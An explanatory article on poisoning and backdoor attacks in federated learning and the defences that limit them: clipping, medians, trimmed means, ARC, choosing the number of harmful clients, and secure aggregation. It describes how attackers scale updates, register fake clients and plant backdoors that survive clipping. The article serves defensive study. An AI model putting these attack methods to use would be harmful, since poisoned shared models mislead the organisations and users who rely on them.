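# Smoothing and robust aggregation against poisoning in federated learning

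## How federated learning averages updates and how one client can spoil the average

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate devices or organisations, called clients. Each client trains on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into the next version of the shared model. The term comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because photographs and typed messages are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. Companies have since used the method for next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

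The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check how a client produced its result. Some clients may be faulty, and an attacker may control others. Poisoning is the corruption of the shared model through harmful data or results from such clients. One family of defences allows for harmful contributions by limiting how far any of them can move the model. The server can shorten long contributions, replace the average with a centre that outliers barely shift, average over time, mix contributions with one another before combining them, or add noise. These defences are needed because of the averaging step, as some simple arithmetic shows.

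### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers. Training changes them to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient is a vector that shows how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Federated training runs in rounds. The server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains on its own data and returns its update, a vector. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round. In the largest experiment by McMahan and colleagues, each client represented one of more than 500,000 people who had posted on a social network, and 200 clients took part in each round.

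What an update contains depends on the variant. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) each client computes one gradient over its data and sends that. The server then sets

new parameters = old parameters − η × (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ)

where n is the number of clients in the round, g₁ is the first client's gradient, p₁ is that client's share of the round's training examples, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In FedAvg (federated averaging) the client takes many such steps by itself, usually on small batches of its data, and only then reports the parameters it ended up with or, equivalently, the change from where it started. The server averages these with the same weights.

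FedAvg is designed to reduce communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues gave 100 clients 500 training images each and had ten of them train per round. FedSGD needed 6,600 rounds to reach 82% accuracy, while FedAvg, with fifty local steps per client per round, needed 630. The reduction is less dependable when clients hold different data. In a second test, they sorted handwritten digits by label before distributing them, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. FedSGD reached 99% accuracy in 483 rounds, while FedAvg with five local steps took 1,000. With 1,200 local steps, FedAvg took 173 rounds, compared with 18 when the digits were shuffled before being distributed.

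The weights p are themselves a minor weakness, because the server usually has to rely on each client to report how much data it holds. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes clients that train on a small dataset and pretend it is a large one to collect a bigger reward. Under weighted averaging, the same lie also gives the client's update more weight. Equal weights of 1/n prevent this, and the arithmetic below uses them.

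### One client against nine

Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients, nine of which send an update of +1 while the tenth sends −100. The mean is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, so the model moves about nine times as far as it would with only the honest updates, and in the wrong direction. The median, which is the middle value when the updates are sorted, is 1. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 2, −100 becomes −2 and the mean becomes (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7. If the tenth client sends −1,000,000 instead, the unclipped mean falls to −99,999.1, but the median and the clipped mean don't change.

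The tenth client can also choose the mean. Since the other nine updates sum to 9, it can make the mean equal any number U by sending 10U − 9. For a mean of −1, it sends −19. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that one client that may send anything can make the weighted sum equal any vector it likes, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses and however many parameters the model has. ("Byzantine" is the older term, from distributed computing, for a participant that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or fault.) They add that the server could cancel the damage by setting that client's weight to zero, but it would have to know which client to exclude.

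The proof assumes that the harmful client can see everyone else's updates, but in practice it can manage with much less. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observe in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that honest updates largely cancel one another once the model is close to its final state. If their sum is near zero, a client that wants to move the model by v can send n × v, because the average divides by n and the model then moves by about v. One client among a thousand is limited to about a thousandth of the influence only if all updates are of similar length, and averaging does not enforce that.

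They call this model replacement because the harmful client's model replaces the shared one. In their experiments, the scaling factor, which also depended on the server's learning rate, was 100. On the image task, one harmful client in one round brought the attacker's chosen behaviour to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on ordinary images. When the attacker only poisoned its training data, without the scaling, it failed to introduce the behaviour in a single round.

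### What the attacker wants and what it can touch

The client that sends −100 at random is carrying out untargeted poisoning, which aims to make the model worse or keep it from converging. A model with a backdoor behaves normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Targeted poisoning without a hidden trigger, such as relabelling every example of one class as another, falls between the two, and *Celtibero* (Molina Coronado, 2024) treats it alongside backdoors. The server's operator can detect untargeted poisoning from ordinary test accuracy, but a backdoor barely changes that accuracy. The operator therefore needs a separate measure for backdoors, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacker-chosen test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

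Poisoning attacks differ in method as well as aim. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a client's training data, and the client then trains on it as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Zhang and colleagues find that attacks on updates are mostly untargeted, while attacks on data, or on both together, are usually targeted.

An attacker who writes the update directly needs far fewer clients than one who only poisons the training data. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight malicious clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor by writing updates directly. Data poisoning took at least fifty times as many, since they report 400 clients in their introduction and 2.5%, which would be about 2,000, in their results section.

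An operator who trusts the clients' software is still exposed to poisoned data. Any data poisoning is also a model poisoning, as the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out, since training on bad data yields a bad update. Conversely, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that an attacker can reproduce the effect of any harmful gradient with poisoned data alone. Their proof covers personalised federated learning, in which clients keep models of their own, and it assumes that the system reliably learns from honest data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) then showed that small amounts of poisoned data can do untargeted damage that, outside simple convex problems, researchers had thought required direct control of the gradients. Assuming that a harmful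 client may send any vector is therefore more reasonable than it looks, and a defence that holds under this assumption also covers poisoned data.

### Honest clients disagree as well

In the ten-client example the nine honest clients all send the same number. Real ones do not, and the reason is only partly chance. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, separate two sources of disagreement. One is noise within a client, which computes its gradient from a limited sample. The other is heterogeneity, the differences between honest clients' data, which make their updates point in different directions even without any noise. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, sort heterogeneity by what differs: the mix of labels, the features of the inputs, the amount of data, or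 the time and place it comes from. ("Non-IID", in their title and throughout this literature, means roughly that clients' data do not come from one common distribution.)

Experimenters usually have one large dataset and must divide it among simulated clients. They commonly use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. The experimenter draws a set for each client, say 60% cats, 30% trucks and 10% other classes, and fills the client's dataset to match. A single number, alpha, controls how uneven the draws are. As alpha grows very large, all clients get the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) varied alpha over a wide range in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. Jimenez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among thirty clients and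 got an even spread at an alpha of 1,000, but at 0.03 some clients lacked whole classes.

Published alphas are hard to compare because papers scale them differently. Hsu and colleagues multiply alpha by each class's overall proportion. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which uses the Dirichlet split for fine-tuning language models, gives every class the full alpha. With ten equally common classes and an alpha of 0.5, a class's share of a client's data has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points under the first convention and about 12 under the second. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes values from 0.1 to 0.5 as generally producing highly skewed clients, which is a fair rule of thumb if one checks which convention is in use.

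Heterogeneity lowers performance even without an attack. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, the accuracy of FedAvg fell as alpha shrank, with the sharpest changes near the extreme where each client holds only one class. Jimenez and colleagues likewise found that performance suffers mainly when the differences between clients are extreme. A test at one moderate alpha may therefore reveal very little. Raj P V and colleagues complain that most studies try a single setting, usually a simple label skew on images, although the same defence can behave very differently under another split. Some datasets have natural divisions, such as handwriting by writer or Shakespeare's lines by speaking role, and need no artificial split.

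### Limiting influence without finding the culprit

In the ten-client example, the median and the clipped mean both gave tolerable results, and neither required deciding which clients were harmful. "Smoothing" here means limiting how much any one update can change the result, whoever sent it. The alternative is to detect suspicious clients and leave them out. Molina Coronado calls the first approach "influence reduction" and the second "detection and filtering".

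Clipping left the mean at 0.7 instead of the honest clients' 1, and it will do so every round while the harmful client takes part. Detecting and removing that client restores the mean to 1.

Harmful updates are hard to filter out when honest clients differ from one another. Suppose eight honest clients send +1, a ninth, also honest but with unusual data, sends +4, and a tenth, harmful but cautious, sends −0.9. A filter that drops every update more than 2 away from the median removes the honest +4 and keeps the harmful −0.9, for a mean of 0.79. Clipping at 2 shortens the +4 without discarding it and gives a mean of 0.91. Both results are well below the honest clients' mean of 1.33. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this difficulty is inherent in federated learning, because its purpose is to take in unusual data, which requires accepting updates that are far from the current model. Eight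 years later, Raj P V and colleagues still report that detectors struggle to tell poisoning from honest heterogeneity.

Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy by revealing only the sum of their updates, also makes poisoning harder to defend against. The server cannot inspect individual updates to detect poisoned ones, nor can it compute the median, which requires the separate values.

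The two families overlap. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, picks the one update closest to its neighbours and ignores the rest, yet surveys classify it as influence reduction. Other rules deliberately combine the two approaches. FLAME filters out outliers, then clips the remaining models and adds noise. Celtibero, Molina Coronado's own rule, works through the model layer by layer. It splits the updates into two groups by direction, drops the group it scores as smaller and tighter, and takes the median of the rest. The second stage is meant to handle what the first misses. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence in favour of such two-stage designs, and its own version lost under 4% accuracy on average across the attacks and settings tested.

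Averaging creates the weakness, but it is also part of several remedies. Averaging across clients reduces honest noise: if ten clients have independent errors of equal size, the error of their mean is about a third as large. McMahan and colleagues saw accuracy swing widely from round to round when one client trained at a time, and less so with more clients. Averaging can also run across rounds. Hsu and colleagues had the server apply a decaying running total of past updates instead of the latest average, which raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9% in their most skewed settings. Their experiment had no attackers, and a running total would carry a harmful update forward along with the rest, so designers of a defence have to choose carefully what to average over time. Averaging can also be applied to the finished model, by adding random noise to its parameters many times and taking a majority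 vote among the noisy copies for each prediction.

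## Deciding how many harmful clients to plan for

Most robust aggregation rules require a value for f, the number of harmful clients to withstand among the n in a round. In Krum, f sets how many neighbours an update must lie close to. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The operator has to choose f in advance, usually without knowing how many clients are harmful. f must be less than half of n, because if half the clients are harmful, the server may be unable to tell them from the honest ones.

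### A few organisations or millions of phones

The choice is simplest in cross-silo learning, where a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting as having up to about 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. The operator of a model shared by ten hospitals can ask how many of the ten might be faulty or compromised, and the answer applies to every round.

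In cross-device learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other small devices, and the server samples a small fraction of them for each round. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) report in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that Gboard samples hundreds to thousands of phones at a time. The number of harmful clients varies by chance from round to round, so f has to be large enough to cover rounds with unusually many.

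Suppose 500 of 10,000 clients (5%) are harmful and the server samples 50 clients per round. A round then contains 2.5 harmful clients on average. The table shows the chance of drawing more than f harmful clients in a single round, and the chance of this happening at least once in 2,000 rounds.

| f | One round | At least one of 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | almost certain |
| 5 | 3.7% | almost certain |
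| 8 | 1 in 1,400 | 77% |
| 10 | 1 in 36,000 | 5.4% |
| 11 | 1 in 220,000 | 0.9% |

An f of 5, twice the average, is too low in about 75 of the 2,000 rounds. To keep the chance of even one such round below 1%, the operator must plan for 11 harmful clients in 50, or 22% of the sample, although only 5% of the population is harmful. The harmful share varies less in larger samples, so with 500 clients per round, an f of 48 is enough, which is under 10% of the sample. One bad round can matter, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their image backdoor with a single update.

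Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a formula for this calculation. If a share b of all clients is harmful, then with probability at least p no round out of T contains more than f harmful clients, provided that

n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(f/n, b)

where D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how far apart two proportions are, and f/n lies between b and one half. In the example above, with p = 99%, the formula asks for an f of 14 where the exact count gives 11, so it errs on the safe side. Allouah and colleagues advise taking the smallest f that satisfies it, because the error that harmful clients can cause grows with f/n.

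If the server samples too few clients, no f below n/2 is large enough. In the extreme case of one client per round, training is safe only if every sampled client is honest. If 5% of clients are harmful, the chance of that over 100 rounds is 0.6%. In a handwriting experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them harmful, Allouah and colleagues found that training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. For a second experiment with only 15 harmful clients, their theory gave a minimum sample of 26 and an f of 11, or 42% of the sample.

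Enlarging the sample eventually stops helping. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them harmful, and 500 rounds, a sample of about 200 brings the lasting error to within a constant factor of the best achievable. Without harmful clients, a larger sample usually keeps speeding up training.

The number of local training steps, K, matters as well. The part of the error that never fades, however long training runs, is at most proportional to

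κ × (σ²/K + ζ²)

Here σ² is the noise in each client's gradients and ζ² is the heterogeneity between honest clients. The robustness coefficient κ (kappa) is the rule's worst squared error divided by the variance of the honest updates. More local steps average out the noise, which leaves harmful clients less random variation to hide in, but they don't reduce heterogeneity. If σ² is 4 and ζ² is 1, going from one step to ten cuts the bracket from 5 to 1.4, but it can't fall below 1 however many steps are used. The result holds only if the step size shrinks as the number of steps grows. In the experiments, raising the number of local steps, K, from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

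### Setting f too low or too high

If the server sets f too low, harmful clients can badly distort the aggregate. Suppose eight honest clients send +1, two harmful ones send −100, and the server uses a trimmed mean with f = 1. It drops one −100 and one +1, leaving eight values with a mean of (7 − 100)/8, or about −11.6. With f = 2, the mean is 1. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that a rule built for too few harmful clients can have unlimited error, and that training with it can diverge.

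Overestimating f has a limited but real cost. If the operator plans for f′ harmful clients and there are actually f, then κ cannot be lower than

f′ / (n − f − f′)

whatever the rule. An operator who plans for 11 in 50, as in the sampling example, faces a floor of 11/37, or 0.30, in a typical round with two harmful clients. Planning for exactly two would lower it to 2/46, or 0.04. The floor is above zero even when every client is honest, because a rule that guards against outliers must sometimes discount honest clients with unusual data.

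Chen and colleagues measured both mistakes with a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, split among 16 clients. The harmful clients sent only random noise. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. Alpha is 0.1 when the clients are very different and 10 when they are similar.

| f used by the rule | None harmful, alpha 0.1 | None harmful, alpha 10 | Four harmful, alpha 0.1 | Four harmful, alpha 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
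| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Planning for three harmful clients when there were four ruined the model, even against this crude attack. Planning for seven lowered performance by less than two points when clients were similar and by about eleven when they were not. An operator with similar clients can therefore set f generously high, while one with very different clients has good reason to estimate the number of harmful clients more precisely.

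Some rules avoid the choice. The median has no f to set, and neither does the rule that Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. Their server estimates, for each client, the probability that it is honest. It begins by trusting everyone and computes the mean of the updates and their typical distance from it. It then lowers the probability of clients that lie unusually far out, recomputes the mean with the probabilities as weights, and repeats until the numbers settle. The estimated share of harmful clients is one minus the average probability, so it can change from round to round. (An implementer should start the probabilities slightly below 1, because the published formula leaves them unchanged if all are exactly 1.)

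With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, eight of them sending reversed and enlarged updates, this Bayesian rule reached 88% accuracy, compared with about 64% for the median and 10% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several selected updates, did equally well, but the experimenters had set the number of updates it kept. Without an attack, the Bayesian rule matched plain averaging. Karakulev and colleagues still assume that harmful clients are a minority, and they tested only moderate heterogeneity, with alpha at 0.5 and 1. None of their attacks was tailored to the rule, so the results don't show how well it works against harmful updates placed close to the honest mean.

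### What an attacker can afford

Experiments often assume that 20% or more of clients are harmful. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues object that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a practical ceiling for an attacker who only poisons data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and writes the updates directly. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 per device. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with such access could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware.

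If 0.01% of phones are harmful, about one in ten rounds of 1,000 phones will include a harmful one. Setting f to 3 keeps the chance that any of 2,000 rounds has more than three harmful phones below 1%. For cross-silo learning, Shejwalkar and colleagues regard direct manipulation of updates as unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

Khan and colleagues tested a large population by training a language model on posts from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow. They treated each of its 342,477 users as a client and sampled 50 per round for 1,500 rounds. The server used the plain mean, and the harmful clients sent updates opposing the direction of the honest average. With 20% of clients harmful, or more than 60,000, the attack heavily damaged the model. Below 5% the model was essentially unaffected, and below 2% they measured no impact.

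This doesn't establish that plain averaging is safe, though it is reassuring about that attack. When 2% of clients are harmful, about 64% of rounds include at least one of them, and a single one can set the mean to anything. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the updates, which may have dampened extreme ones. On three other datasets, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that direct manipulation by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy under plain averaging from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwriting, from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. They call this "highly robust", but the same paper describes a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. Their evidence is stronger for simple defences, which kept the loss below 1% in most settings even when 1% of clients were harmful.

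All these budgets assume that the attacker needs real devices. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) points out that an attacker can instead register fake clients and run many of them on one computer. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) had already warned that enough fake identities can outweigh any number of honest clients. Fake clients have no real training data, but Cao and Gong's attack did not need any. With one fake client for every ten genuine ones, it cut accuracy on the shopping records by 32%, even though the server used a trimmed mean and knew how many fakes were in each round.

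Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, arguing that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Gboard requires an attestation token, a certificate that the request comes from a genuine client, to protect against networks of hijacked or simulated devices. The realistic value of f therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to enrol. An operator with strong attestation can plan for a small fraction of 1%, but if anyone can sign up with an email address, the price of a phone doesn't limit how many clients an attacker can create.

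### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, further limits which defences can be used. In the simplest version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 3 and 5 and agree on 40, the server receives 43 and −35. It can't work out either update from these numbers, but they add up to the correct sum, 8. Plain averaging still works, but Krum, the Bayesian rule and the median do not, because they need the individual updates.

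Clients can clip their own updates, but a harmful client can skip that step. *RoFL* (2021) and later systems therefore make each client attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the permitted length, which reveals nothing else about the update. *RoFL* found limits on update length attractive but imperfect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

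*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three exchanges between server and clients to compute each sum, while the best comparable system needed 9 to 13 for a thousand clients. The paper's tests assume that at most 5% of clients are harmful. *NOMAI* (2026) uses committees to check that each hidden gradient is within a length limit before adding it to the sum. In both systems, a harmful client can still send any update within the limit.

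Another option is to sum the updates in groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) proposes. Grouping makes it harder to stay within f, because one harmful client spoils its whole group's average. If the server splits 50 clients into ten groups of five, four harmful clients in different groups make up 8% of the clients but spoil 40% of the averages. Smaller groups reduce this problem but reveal more about each member.

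*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) describes a protocol in which two servers together run distance-based rules such as Krum while the updates stay private. The servers must not collude, and Ma and colleagues argue that a single organisation can rarely guarantee this for machines it runs itself. *zPROBE* (2022) notes that an earlier scheme, BREA, shows the server the distances between updates, so one client colluding with the server could expose all the updates.

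Google has recently taken a different approach for Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data that only publicly logged programs running inside protected server hardware can decrypt. Google designed the system for privacy, but it also affects poisoning. The programs can compute more than sums, so in principle they could use a median or any other robust rule. Because the phones no longer compute the updates, an attacker who controls some of them can influence the model only by poisoning the data they upload.

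## Limiting the size of each update

Clipping is among the cheapest of these defences. The server measures the length of an update u, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and replaces u with

u × min(1, C / length of u)

where C is the threshold. With C = 1, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while an update of length 0.5 stays as it is. The server then averages as usual. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the computing cost on a par with plain averaging, whereas Krum's grows with the square of the number of clients. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, clipping had the same accuracy as the plain average, 86.6%, while Krum reached 46.9%.

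### What the threshold guarantees

After clipping, no update is longer than C. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together, so f harmful clients contribute at most fC to the sum and at most

fC / n

to the average. The server's learning rate multiplies this bound. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, C times the harmful clients' combined weight replaces fC/n.

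With n = 100 clients, f = 5 of them harmful, and a clipping limit of C = 1, the harmful clients can move the average by at most 0.05 in a round. If they push in the same direction for 200 rounds, the total reaches 10, ten times the clipping limit. Pushes in random directions would mostly cancel and add up to about 0.7. Because clipping doesn't restrict the direction of updates, it stops a sudden attack much more reliably than one spread over many rounds.

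Honest clients' updates can limit how far a slow attack moves the model. If they undo 2% of the displacement in each round, the displacement levels off near 2.5, where that 2% equals the 0.05 the attacker adds per round. If the honest clients have no data relevant to the behaviour the attacker is changing, their updates don't reverse the displacement, and it reaches 10.

### Fixed thresholds and thresholds that follow the updates

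The simplest choice is a fixed C, but the right value varies widely between tasks. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) reports typical update lengths from 0.22 to 135 across six federated tasks. Honest updates also usually shrink as the model converges, so a fixed C gives an attacker more influence later in training, according to the analysis of clipping in *RoFL*, the secure-aggregation system with proofs of update length. In the example above, if honest updates all point the same way and shrink from length 1 to 0.25 while C stays the same, the harmful clients' push grows from 5% of the honest contribution to 21%.

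Andrew and colleagues let C follow a chosen quantile of the lengths. Each client reports one bit, which records whether its update was within C, and the server sets

new C = old C × exp(−0.2 × (b − γ))

where b is the share of clients within C and γ is the target share, 0.5 for the median. If every update exceeds C, the threshold grows by about 10.5% a round and increases tenfold in about 23 rounds. The server needs only the sum of the bits, so the method works with secure aggregation. Harmful clients can lie about their bit, but 5% of clients doing so can only move the threshold from the honest clients' median to about their 47th or 53rd percentile.

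This scheme was designed for privacy, and the experiments had no attackers. On five of the six tasks, clipping at the median did about as well as the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. On the sixth, a logistic regression on StackOverflow posts, clipping at the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed threshold scored 56.1.

Google's experience with Gboard is more mixed. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a fixed threshold gave equal or slightly better models than an adaptive one and was more dependable when thousands of phones took part in each round. One adaptive run, for a German model, made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. For British English, they ran the adaptive method until the median settled, then fixed C at 5. This is a sensible compromise for an operator who can do a trial run, though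 fixing the threshold brings back the problem of shrinking updates.

A server that sees the length of each update can compute the median length directly and clip to it. The mean length would be as easy to manipulate as the mean update. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) clips to the current round's median, and *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) applies each round's median to the next. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes FLAME as also clipping to the median, after its filtering step.

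*RoFL* recommends setting C to 1.5 times the median, arguing that a limit at the median would shorten half the updates and slow training drastically. Andrew and colleagues saw no such slowdown, but they had raised the server's learning rate to compensate for the shorter updates. The higher rate also amplifies harmful clients' updates, so doubling it while halving C leaves the bound on their influence unchanged.

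### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, derive the threshold from f. Their scheme, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sorts the updates by length, computes

k = 2 × (f/n) × (n − f), rounded down

and shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next one. With n = 100 and f = 5, k is 9, so the nine longest updates shrink to the length of the tenth. Since k is always at least f, the k + 1 longest updates include at least one honest one. No update can therefore enter the aggregation longer than the longest honest update.

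ARC is a preparatory step for a robust rule such as the trimmed mean or the median. If the rule has robustness coefficient κ, then with ARC in front the coefficient is at most

κ + 2f / (n − 2f)

which is never more than 3κ. In the example the addition is 10/90, or 0.11.

A fixed threshold C has no such guarantee. Suppose all honest clients send the same update of length 10 and C is 1. The honest updates have zero variance, so any finite κ requires zero error, but clipping shortens the correct answer from length 10 to length 1. ARC would not change the honest updates, because its threshold would be 10.

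ARC also prevents a robust rule from producing an output longer than any honest update. For example, if the honest updates are (0, 1) and (1, 0), both of length 1, and the harmful update is (1, 1), the median of each entry gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41. ARC first shortens the harmful update to about (0.71, 0.71), so the median has length 1.

ARC's gains in experiments were large where honest clients' data differed most. Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with ten honest clients and one harmful one, using robust rules that mixed similar updates before aggregating them, and recorded the worst result from five attacks. When they sorted the digits by label before dividing them among the clients, accuracy was about 15% without clipping and above 85% with ARC. At an alpha of 0.1, ARC raised accuracy from below 65% to just under 98%, and at 0.5 or above it made little difference.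 With seven harmful clients, however, ARC raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80% even at an alpha of 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, with one harmful client among 17, the figures were as follows, in per cent:

| Rule | Alpha 0.2, no clipping | Alpha 0.2, ARC | Alpha 0.075, no clipping | Alpha 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |

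Training without harmful clients reached 76.5% and 70%. All these scores are the highest accuracy at any point in a run, so they would not reflect any later decline.

In the same paper, how well a fixed threshold worked varied with the attack, the number of harmful clients, and how much the honest clients differed. With three harmful clients and ten honest ones, a threshold of C = 2 protected the digit model against clients that reversed the honest average, but training collapsed when the harmful clients used wrong labels instead. In a group of 15 clients, the same threshold was the best fixed choice against three harmful clients, but accuracy fell below 50% against four. When honest clients differed as much as possible, a threshold of 20 worked better than 2.

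Theory explains only part of ARC's advantage. Allouah and colleagues prove that ARC can beat the usual limit on robust training if honest gradients are small at the start. Their main theorem applies only when the share of harmful clients is within about 0.16% of the breakdown point, and their experiments used too few clients to set the share that precisely. One experiment does support the condition on initial gradients. ARC's advantage shrank as they scaled up the initial parameters and disappeared at five times the normal scale.

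### Making every update the same length

The server could also rescale every update to length C, which shortens long updates and lengthens short ones. Harmful clients still contribute at most fC/n to the average. Unlike clipping with a fixed C, this also prevents harmful updates from being longer than honest ones late in training.

Rescaling every update to the same length discards all information about size. Suppose a model has one parameter, eight clients send +0.1 and two send −1. The mean is −0.12, and clipping at 1 would leave it unchanged because no update is longer than 1. Rescaling every update to length 1 gives (8 − 2)/10 = +0.6, so the model moves in the opposite direction. With one parameter, rescaling turns the average into a vote in which a small update counts as much as a large one. Rescaling also magnifies the small, noisy updates of clients whose data the model already fits,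 so the server has to reduce its learning rate over time for the model to converge.

Very low clipping thresholds give most updates the same length, and they can work well. On both StackOverflow tasks that Andrew and colleagues tested, the best fixed threshold was the lowest they tried, which clipped roughly nine in ten updates or more to the same length. One of these tasks is the logistic regression on which the median did worse. The runs included a little noise in proportion to C, which favours low thresholds, so they don't show how well equal lengths would work without noise.

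### Backdoors that stay within the limit

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) made the early case for clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and treated each of its 3,383 writers as a client with about 100 images. Thirty clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s, while honest clients held correctly labelled copies of such digits. In the main tests, 3.3% or 0.33% of clients were malicious, equivalent to one in every round or one every ten rounds. Even without a defence, the backdoor weakened once the malicious share fell below 1%.

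Sun and colleagues then assumed that the attacker was present in every round and knew the threshold. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but thresholds of 5 and 10 did not. A threshold of 3 limits one client among 30 to moving the average by 0.1. When they kept the threshold at 5 and added a little random noise to each parameter, the backdoor weakened again, at little cost to accuracy. (Anyone repeating the test should note that the text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation.)

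Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied that the choice of backdoor had made the defence look better than it was. They used inputs that honest clients rarely or never hold, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, or 7s from old Swedish church records labelled as 1s. The attacker took part once every ten rounds, and the server clipped updates at 2 for images and 1.5 for a sentiment classifier. Backdoors survived clipping whether the attacker kept its updates within the limit or only poisoned its data. The attack weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same rare inputs, but remained fairly strong when they held half of those examples.

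Wang and colleagues also proved, under some conditions on the network, that if small changes to an input can fool a model, then a small change to its parameters can plant a backdoor. The parameter change needed grows only with the square root of the number of targeted inputs. A threshold low enough to rule out every such change would also block ordinary learning.

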